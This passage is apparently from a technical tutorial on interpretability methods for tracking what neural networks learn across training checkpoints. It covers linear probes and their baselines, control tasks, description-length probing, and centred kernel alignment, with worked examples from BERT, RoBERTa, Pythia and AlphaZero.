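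A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the activations of two equally common classes have means +μu and −μu, where u is a direction of length one, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every direction and μ/s = 2. A frozen probe looks along its own fixed direction, at an angle θ to u. Along that direction the class means are only ±μ cos θ, but the noise is still s. The accuracy is therefore

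$$\text{accuracy}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cos\theta}{s}\right) = \Phi(2\cos\theta)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Rotation since the frozen probe's checkpoint | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.977 | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| Refitted probe | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

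The classes are equally well separated in every column. At 90 degrees the frozen probe performs at chance, and beyond that it misclassifies most examples, because each class now lies on the other's former side. Someone who fitted a probe early in training and applied it to later checkpoints could easily mistake this drop in accuracy for forgetting.

A frozen probe can also score highly while the format is still changing. In this example, its accuracy exceeds 0.9 once the direction is within 50 degrees of its final position. If μ/s were 4, 71 degrees would be close enough. A shift common to both classes can lower accuracy even without rotation. If every activation moves by 2s along the probe's direction, accuracy drops to 0.75 because the probe's cut-off is now in the wrong place. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean activation corrects this, as does scoring by AUROC, which depends only on how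 the examples rank.

Rotations of this size occur in practice. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2023) fitted probes to successive checkpoints of BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in masked words, and measured the angles between the probes' subspaces. These subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and by 5 to 20 degrees by the end of training. Some of this rotation may come from the fitting, since two probes trained on different samples from the same checkpoint would also differ in direction. Measuring the angle between two such probes would show how much. Between runs with different random seeds, the angles exceeded 80 degrees, so a probe frozen from one run should be of little use in another.

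### The untrained network and the raw input

When probes are refitted at each checkpoint, their accuracy needs a baseline before it can show when the model learned something. Chance is often too low a baseline, because a probe may beat it before the model has learned anything. In an untrained transformer, each head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current and earlier positions. At the second position, about half of a head's output therefore comes from the first token, which may be enough for a probe to tell whether that token was a number. At position 200, the preceding token contributes only about one part in 200. The fair baseline is therefore a probe fitted to the step-0 checkpoint with the same inputs and positions.

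Probes on untrained networks often score surprisingly well. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed BERT at step 0 and obtained F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 60% for both parts of speech and coreference (deciding which expressions refer to the same thing). They suggest that the probes memorised each word's vector, which is random but fixed. Such a probe can guess that "table" is a noun even though the network has learned nothing.

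The baseline must also have the same trainable parts as the network under test. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested whether small language models represent who did what to whom. They froze the transformer layers but let the token embeddings adapt to the task, so they did the same with an untrained model as the baseline. The untrained model reached an F1 of 24 to 26%, against 36 to 45% for the pretrained models. They credit the difference of 12 to 19 points to pretraining. They compared model sizes at the end of pretraining rather than successive checkpoints, but subtracting the untrained score works equally well for a series of checkpoints.

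A probe on the raw input helps separate what the network computes from what it receives. Because a layer's output depends entirely on what went in, processing can make information about the input easier to extract but can't add any. If a probe on the input embeddings already succeeds, a high score in layer 10 doesn't show when the network learned to compute the probed property.

### Control tasks

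Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

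"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe gained just 0.1 points on the real tags but memorised far more of the random ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

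| Representation (linear probe) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's trained word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer's accuracy is hardly better than that of untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang argue that it still represents grammar, because word identity is harder to extract there and the probe must rely on something else. This is plausible, but 10.5 points of the second layer's 10.8-point lead in selectivity come from its lower accuracy on random tags. If selectivity rises during training, it could therefore mean mainly that the network is discarding word identity. Plotting accuracy on real and random tags separately would show which one is changing.

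*Probing via Prompting* (2022) traces this problem to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could learn random tags. A random tag is a function of the word, so a network that represents the word already contains most of what any probe needs to predict the tag. The paper's own method, which extracts a property by prompting the model instead of fitting a classifier to its activations, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

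Control labels are now often designed around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest scored higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for checkpoints would identify what else changes during training and might predict the label, then shuffle labels among activations that match on that factor.

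### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to predict the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces it with the length, in bits, of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter this message can be.

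In the simpler of their two versions, the *online code*, Alice sends the n labels in S blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and repeat this until the end:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

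where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ examples. Suppose there are 1,600 yes-or-no labels, in blocks ending at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. At a late checkpoint, 100 examples are enough for the probe to give every correct label a probability of 0.95, which costs 0.074 bits per label. The message takes 100 + 1,500 × 0.074 = 211 bits. At an earlier checkpoint the probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 800 examples and only then reaches 0.95, so the message takes 800 + 800 × 0.074 = 859 bits. The fully trained probes are equally accurate at both checkpoints, but the later network makes the variable much easier to learn.

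Voita and Titov's other version, the *variational code*, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a probe that needs many precise weights has a longer code. On ELMo's word vectors, which are computed before any context is added, their probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits against 302). Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none produced a shorter code for them.

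Code length also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech in ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, whereas the code length was 192 kilobits against 294. Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, and they mostly do, except on coreference in the second layer. There, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code is shorter (55 against 65). A researcher whose date depends on a small difference in code length should therefore check that both codes give the same date. The labels and blocks must also be the same at every checkpoint, since the code length depends on both.

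### Saturated probes

A saturated probe scores close to its maximum from the first checkpoint, so it cannot show when a property emerged during training. Suppose a probe's accuracy starts at 96.3%, the score for the untrained layers, and ends at 96.6%, the score for ELMo's second layer. Any threshold up to 96.3% puts the onset at step 0. A threshold between 96.3% and 96.6% gives a date that depends largely on noise, because the standard error with 1,000 test words is about 0.6 points.

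More powerful probes make saturation more likely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, first tried small multi-layer probes on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Even on the untrained network, these scored far higher than linear probes, sometimes close to the maximum. Their curves therefore could not show when the network learned, so the team used linear probes instead.

Saturation can also hide later changes. In the Gaussian example, a mean-to-noise ratio of 3 gives an accuracy of 0.9987, so accuracy barely rises if the ratio doubles over the rest of training. Xun's classifier on Pythia was nearly perfect from the first checkpoint tested, so its accuracy would also have hidden any later strengthening.

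Researchers can test earlier checkpoints, give the probe fewer examples, hold out harder items or measure code length. Hewitt and Liang reduced a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Each of these changes can also move the onset, because a weaker probe needs a clearer signal. Researchers should therefore fix both the probe and the threshold in advance.

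### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learns by playing against itself, using a neural network that proposes moves and predicts the result. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed all 20 blocks of this network across a million training steps for concepts such as king safety, threats and whether a player can capture the queen. They took some concept definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 others.

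They used positions from human games at every checkpoint, because the program's own games would have changed as it learned. For concepts with a numerical value c they fitted a linear regression and scored its predictions ĉ on 30,000 held-out positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing the mean c̄ scores 0. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which forces most weights to zero. They chose the penalty strength separately for each regression. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board input and to random targets.

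Linear probes began to predict many concepts more accurately at about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training, and the network's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position were poor at first, improved after step 16,000 and levelled off at about step 128,000. From step 64,000 on, their r² exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. A second training run gave very similar results. The reported turning points are successive doublings of the step count, so they are only approximate.

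Linear probes could read the number of pieces each player has at every training step and in every layer, including the input, so the curve for this concept doesn't show when the network learned anything. The *difference* between the two sides' piece counts became readable only after training, even though a linear probe that can read both counts could subtract them. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to their penalty, which lets a probe use only a small part of the input, whereas later layers store the difference compactly. Without the penalty, a probe would probably have found the difference at step 0.

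In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for material imbalance peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply in later layers. The network may use these quantities in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or convert them into a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who probed only the last layer would misjudge when the network learned to compute them, or miss them.

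A middling score is hard to interpret, because the network may have its own version of the concept. A probe trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's network made some of its worst errors on 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White. In all 12, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them itself.

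### Grammar before facts in RoBERTa and BERT

Liu and colleagues trained their own copy of RoBERTa for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. Only one of their five sets of tests uses trained linear probes. In that set, which covers grammatical labels such as parts of speech, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. The other sets test the model's own predictions, for example by masking a word in a factual statement. Most measurements of factual knowledge and common sense needed more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score, and the model never learned many of the reasoning tasks.

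These figures depend on how progress is defined. Liu and colleagues define it as the steps needed to reach a given share of the *maximum score*, but describe the grammar result as a share of the *improvement*. If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, 97% of the maximum is 0.92 and 97% of the improvement is 0.94, which a slowly rising curve may reach much later. Neither measure works if the model gets worse. On one reasoning task, the untrained network scored best, so both measures would put the learning at step 0.

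Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied early training in more detail. The public BERT checkpoints began at step 20,000, when many scores were already close to final, so the team retrained the missing part and saved 29 checkpoints. Together with the public checkpoints, they had 290 models from five random seeds, and they fitted 2,610 probes for nine tasks. Most scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and topic passed 90% of their final values by step 10,000, which is 0.5% of training. Those for grammatical relations and coreference took until about step 100,000, and name recognition kept improving after that, mainly for people and organisations.

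They also measured code length, which kept falling for parts of speech after the F1 score had levelled off. For question answering, the F1 score stayed near its 50% baseline throughout, but code length still fell. Their probes learn a weighted average of all layers, and the weights show where the information is easiest to extract. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the weights for all tasks shifted towards the lower half of the network, then back up. The familiar arrangement, with simple properties in lower layers and sentence meaning in higher ones, appeared only late in training.

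The order of learning has been consistent across studies. A 2019 study by Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found that an older type of network learns parts of speech before topics. Liu and colleagues found the same general order with different training texts, and the BERT study found it with all five seeds. The points in training at which abilities appear don't carry over from one study to another, because the studies use different thresholds and tasks. RoBERTa's poor results on reasoning come from a model with 125 million parameters and don't establish a limit of pretraining.

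The order is less certain to apply to the much larger models that generate text from left to right. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues expected it to, but when they tested public checkpoints of several such models, including Pythia, the scores had already converged at the earliest checkpoint available. Pythia's checkpoints now start at step 0, which removes that obstacle for at least one model family.

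### Probes on newer checkpoint suites

Recent studies probe for subtler properties than parts of speech. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tracks whether a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B can detect if the surrounding text is true. Up to step 1,000, the model memorised true and false statements alike. The study then distinguishes a middle phase, from step 3,000 to 80,000, and a late one. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers, so no single layer could be used to date its emergence.

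*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether a probe can identify which of six options the preceding text has assigned to an item. During training, accuracy rose above the chance level of 0.167 in the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy showed no reliable trend and ended at or below chance. The study excludes Pythia-2.8B because of its duplicated weights.

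The main statistic in that study is the rank correlation between training step and accuracy, which is 1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The p-value of 0.0004 is what seven checkpoints in perfect order would give (2 of 5,040 possible orderings). This is good evidence that accuracy rose, but it does not show when, since a steady climb and a sudden jump with slight rises before and after it have the same rank correlation. The probes also read only one fixed middle layer, so the smaller models might hold the information in other layers.

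Newer OLMo checkpoints allow more precise dating. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the start of OLMo 2 1B's training, one every thousand steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. It tests the probes on grammatical constructions absent from their training split and requires their scores to exceed what the individual words alone would predict. Because accuracy can level off early, the paper proposes a complementary metric for the period that follows. It also covers OLMo 3 7B, but with only 20 checkpoints across about 10 trillion tokens. The average gap between them is roughly half a trillion tokens, more than Pythia's entire training run.

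*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's own answers during pretraining, using models up to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The model has to pick out one of nine numbered sentences, so chance accuracy is one in nine. The researchers take whichever of the nine labels has the highest logit as its answer, which gives a usable measurement even at early checkpoints, when the model may not yet follow instructions. A separate experiment examines how information spreads through random networks, where a probe's success cannot be a result of training.

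## Comparing checkpoints with centred kernel alignment

A linear probe detects only the variable the researcher chose, so a series of probes can miss changes in variables that nobody thought to label. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a layer's activations at two checkpoints without labels, so a researcher can scan every layer and checkpoint of a run before deciding what to probe for. The score is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it can stay close to 1 while a network loses a capability, or drop close to 0 when nothing the network uses has changed.

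### Why matching neuron with neuron fails

A layer's activations on n inputs form a matrix X, with one row for each input and one column for each of the layer's p neurons. Y is the corresponding matrix from another checkpoint. Comparing X and Y column by column cannot work for runs with different seeds, because the random initial weights influence which neuron takes on which role, and two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons compute the same function.

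Within one training run, the numbering of neurons stays fixed, but information can still move between them. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 carry two unrelated variables of equal variance, and their activations rotate together by 45 degrees between checkpoints. Each neuron's correlation with its earlier activations drops to 0.71, and after a 90-degree rotation it would be zero. In both cases, the two neurons together still carry the same information. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured rotations of about 45 degrees between early BERT checkpoints.

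A similarity score should ignore such rotations, but in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why it should not ignore every invertible linear transformation. The argument for ignoring them all is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any stretching or skewing of the activations. If that layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW for any invertible matrix A. The practical reason against it is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a score that ignores all of them is generally the same for every pair of networks. Activations in Pythia-2.8B have 2,560 dimensions, so with 2,000 inputs the score could not distinguish between any two checkpoints.

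Their other reason is that the size of a direction matters in a network. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different seeds agree mainly in their largest directions. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want a score that stays the same when neurons are rotated, reflected or reordered (all *orthogonal* transformations) or when all activations are multiplied by one constant, but changes when a single direction stretches or shrinks.

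### The formula and its estimators

Linear CKA has these properties. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y with a column of X, so the numerator is large when neurons at the two checkpoints respond to the same inputs. It also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are n × n tables of how similar the inputs are to one another. Rotation leaves these tables alone. If Y = XR for an orthogonal matrix R, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and the score is 1.

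The general form allows other ways of measuring similarity between inputs, called kernels. If K and L are the two tables and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that subtracts means, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. With the dot-product kernel, the formula reduces to the linear one. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. A smaller σ gives more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both kernels in most experiments, and most later studies use the linear one.

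The plain formula overestimates similarity when there are few inputs. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise of width p, measured on n inputs, it gives about p/(n + p). At the width of Pythia-2.8B, that is 0.91 for 256 inputs, 0.50 for 2,560 and 0.025 for 100,000. If two models are tested on the same small sample, the wider one could look more stable only because it is wider.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each input's similarity to itself. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use an unbiased estimator that sets the diagonals to zero, giving K̃ and L̃:

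$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right)$$

The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries, and the others take over the job of centring. Since the activations for a whole dataset may not fit in memory, they compute this for k minibatches and average:

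$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(X_iX_i^\top,Y_iY_i^\top)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(X_iX_i^\top,X_iX_i^\top)}\,\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(Y_iY_i^\top,Y_iY_i^\top)}}$$

They used batches of 256 and ten passes over the test data. The result converges to the same value for any batch size, but only if the numerator and the two parts of the denominator are averaged separately, as they were here. Averaging the finished CKA scores from each batch gives a different quantity. For unrelated activations, the unbiased version can be slightly negative.

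Neither estimator corrects for dependence between inputs. A thousand tokens from one document provide far less information than a thousand independent examples, so sampling a few positions from each of many texts is better.

### SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes distance

Older comparisons mostly use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and another in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the average of all these correlations. Because CCA can reweight neurons freely, the score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of X or Y, and a tiny, noisy direction counts as much as a large one.

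*SVCCA* limits the noise by first discarding the smallest directions in each layer, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all directions but gives a correlation more weight if its direction accounts for more of the activations in X. Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a different approach and asks how far apart the two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation:

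$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*$$

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If both matrices first have their Frobenius norm scaled to 1, the distance lies between 0 and 2.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several of these scores on ten image networks that differed only in their seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. The networks had ten layers, so the CCA methods were hardly better than guessing. But on transformers, all the scores did better than chance, and CKA's advantage largely disappeared.

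### Reference checkpoint, inputs and heat maps

Most studies compare each checkpoint with the final one. The resulting curve measures similarity to the model wherever training happened to stop, and it must end at 1 because the last checkpoint is identical to itself. In Pythia, the learning rate falls for most of the run, so late checkpoints resemble the last one partly because each update changes the weights less.

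Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows how fast a layer is changing, if the checkpoints are equally spaced, but not how much it has changed in total, because small changes can add up. Suppose one feature dominates a layer, and its pattern of values across the inputs turns by 9 degrees in the same direction between each checkpoint and the next. CKA between neighbouring checkpoints is then cos² 9° = 0.976. After ten such changes the pattern is at right angles to the original, and CKA between the first and last checkpoints is 0.

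Comparing a layer across seeds shows how much of its structure recurs between runs. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA between every pair of seeds for language models trained on formal grammars, treating attention and MLP outputs separately. Separating them makes sense in a transformer because the residual stream is similar after consecutive layers, even if those layers add quite different things.

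Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, and its axes determine what it can show.

| Axes | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints against checkpoints, one layer | Periods of little change appear as bright squares, with faster change at their borders |
| Layers against layers, one checkpoint | Neighbouring layers that do little to alter the activations |
| Layers during training against layers at the end | How close each layer is to its final form, and whether its content later moves to another depth |
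| Layers of one seed against layers of another | Structure that recurs between runs |

Comparing a network's layers with each other can show that the network is deeper than it needs to be. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image network eight times, more than half of the network closely resembled its last layer. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that the extra depth was wasted, because their accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network.

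The inputs matter as much as the reference. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only changes in CKA on a fixed dataset because the absolute values depend on the data. A study of induction heads should use repeated sequences because ordinary text may rarely activate them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which token positions are compared. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared copies of a language model that had each learned to translate English into a different Indian language. In layer 36, CKA between copies was often above 0.95 on the English tokens, but below 0.20 for some pairs on the translated tokens. Averaging over all positions would have hidden both results.

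### Losing a small but essential feature

Suppose X consists of two centred features that are uncorrelated across the inputs, with squared norms of 100 and 1. The large one might reflect how common the current token is, and the small one whether the preceding token was A. Y comes from a later checkpoint that has kept the large feature and lost the small one. YᵀX then has a single non-zero entry, 100, so

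$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}=0.99995$$

If the small feature carried the whole capability, removing it leaves the network unable to complete "A B ... A" but changes CKA by only one part in 20,000. Likewise, a capability that forms through the growth of such a feature would leave the CKA curve almost flat.

The reason becomes clear when one writes CKA in terms of principal components:

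$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Here each u is a component's pattern of values across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λ is the variance it explains. The formula weights a component by its variance in X times its variance in Y, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance at both checkpoints gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. The formula doesn't account for whether later layers use the feature.

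The other measures give different results on the example, and replacing the small feature with an unrelated one of the same size distinguishes them further.

| Change in the small feature | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.99995 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Replaced | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0198 |

SVCCA misses both changes because the large feature alone explains 99.01% of the variance, which is just enough for SVCCA to discard the small one. Plain CCA detects the replacement because it gives both features equal weight, but it misses the loss because it averages over the directions of the smaller representation. Procrustes distance responds to both changes, but only weakly. One remedy is to remove the largest component from X and Y before comparing them. CKA would then be 0 after a replacement. A linear probe for the small feature would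 also reveal the problem, but researchers would only train one if they already suspected that the feature mattered.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show that this happens in a real network. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and used a linear probe to measure how well the rest predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable when its score exceeded the typical difference between two seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

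| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA is the most sensitive measure here, but it also reacts strongly to harmless differences. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models trained with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA did better on this test and distinguished a change of seed from a shift of three layers up or down.

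Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure ranked differences in behaviour. When layers varied in depth and seed, the rank correlation with the accuracy of the sentiment probe was 0.905 for CKA, 0.890 for Procrustes distance and 0.829 for PWCCA. When they deleted components, CKA's correlation fell to 0.751, while the other two were near 0.87. No measure predicted errors on a stress test with numbers well, and the highest correlation there was 0.122. Procrustes distance was the most consistent overall, so it is a good second measure to report.

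Their detection threshold would be too lenient for checkpoints of one run, which share their initial weights and may differ much less than two runs with different seeds do. A threshold based on how much the score varies across input samples is better for these checkpoints.

### Low scores without a change in function

CKA can also fall when a network still works in the same way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving some of the points in X far enough in one direction lowers the score sharply, even though the following layer can easily ignore that direction. A single point is enough. As it moves away, CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

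$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where x̂ is the point's original position and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ². With 10,000 inputs, an x̂ of typical size and D = 100, the limit is 0.001. The other 9,999 inputs have not moved at all.

They repeated this with an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They shifted a group of activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, and CKA fell to nearly 0. One linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image had a similar effect, but the shift had to be very large.

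They also trained networks to produce a chosen heat map while keeping their original outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they made all layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made all layers look different. Other networks produced heat maps in the shape of a goblin or a Christmas tree, with at least 85.3% accuracy. We can therefore learn little from a map alone about how a network computes its outputs. These results don't show that published maps are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim to produce a particular map.

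Extreme inputs also occur naturally. Wide or deep image networks often have a long run of layers with similar representations, which appear as a bright block in the heat map. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images whose activations were far larger than those of the other images. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

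More important for studies of training, the block appears early but the images responsible for it keep changing. Heat maps could therefore look the same from one checkpoint to the next while the underlying activations change considerably. In language models, the equivalent might be a position with unusually large activations, such as the first token of each text. Recomputing CKA without the largest activations shows how much they contribute.

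Other remedies change the activations or the measure. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips extreme values at the 95th percentile and scales every activation vector to length 1 before computing unbiased CKA. This limits the influence of any one input but discards real differences in activation size. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes CKNNA, a variant that compares only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours at both checkpoints. Shifting a whole cluster should affect CKNNA less, since points in the cluster keep most of their neighbours.

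An RBF kernel with a small σ has a similar effect but matches layers less accurately. Davari and colleagues found that their shift did not affect CKA when σ was 0.2 times the median distance between inputs. At that setting, Kornblith and colleagues had matched only 80.6% of layers correctly, compared with 99.3% when σ was 0.8 times the median.

### Which layers settle first

The best-known result from comparing layers over time comes from *SVCCA*, where Raghu and colleagues reported that layers settle into their final form from the bottom up. They compared every layer during training with every layer at the end, in two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, and only the very top layers departed from this order. To save computation, they then stopped updating each layer at a point in training that matched its depth, so the third of ten layers would freeze after 30% of the run. The networks ended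 up more accurate on new images. The improved accuracy is better evidence for the order than the similarity scores are, because SVCCA matched layers poorly in the later test.

Some of this order may be unavoidable. A layer's activations depend on every layer below it, so changes lower down also alter the activations higher up, even if the upper weights stay fixed. Early layers may also start closer to their final state. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained image networks, although the features they detected looked completely different. It therefore helps to calculate how much of the initial gap a layer has closed:

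$$g(t)=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(t)-\mathrm{CKA}(0)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(0)}$$

where CKA(t) compares the checkpoint at step t with the final one. An early layer that has gone from 0.8 to 0.9 and a late layer that has gone from 0.2 to 0.6 have both closed half of their gap. With a threshold of 0.85, the early layer would have "converged" and the late layer would appear far behind.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, studied the same question in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They computed linear CKA between each checkpoint and the last, separately for the attention and MLP outputs added to the residual stream. In every model, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. Larger models also approached their final state sooner than smaller ones. After 20% of training, CKA in the 2.8B model averaged about 0.8 for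 MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

They used the deduplicated models, so the faulty files of the standard 2.8B model do not affect this result. Their inputs were the last batch of the training data, which for Pythia is about two million tokens. That is enough to make the bias towards wide models negligible if they used all positions in the comparison. The timing is fairly coarse because they tested checkpoints 10,000 steps apart in this part of training, and the 20% mark falls between steps 23,000 and 33,000.

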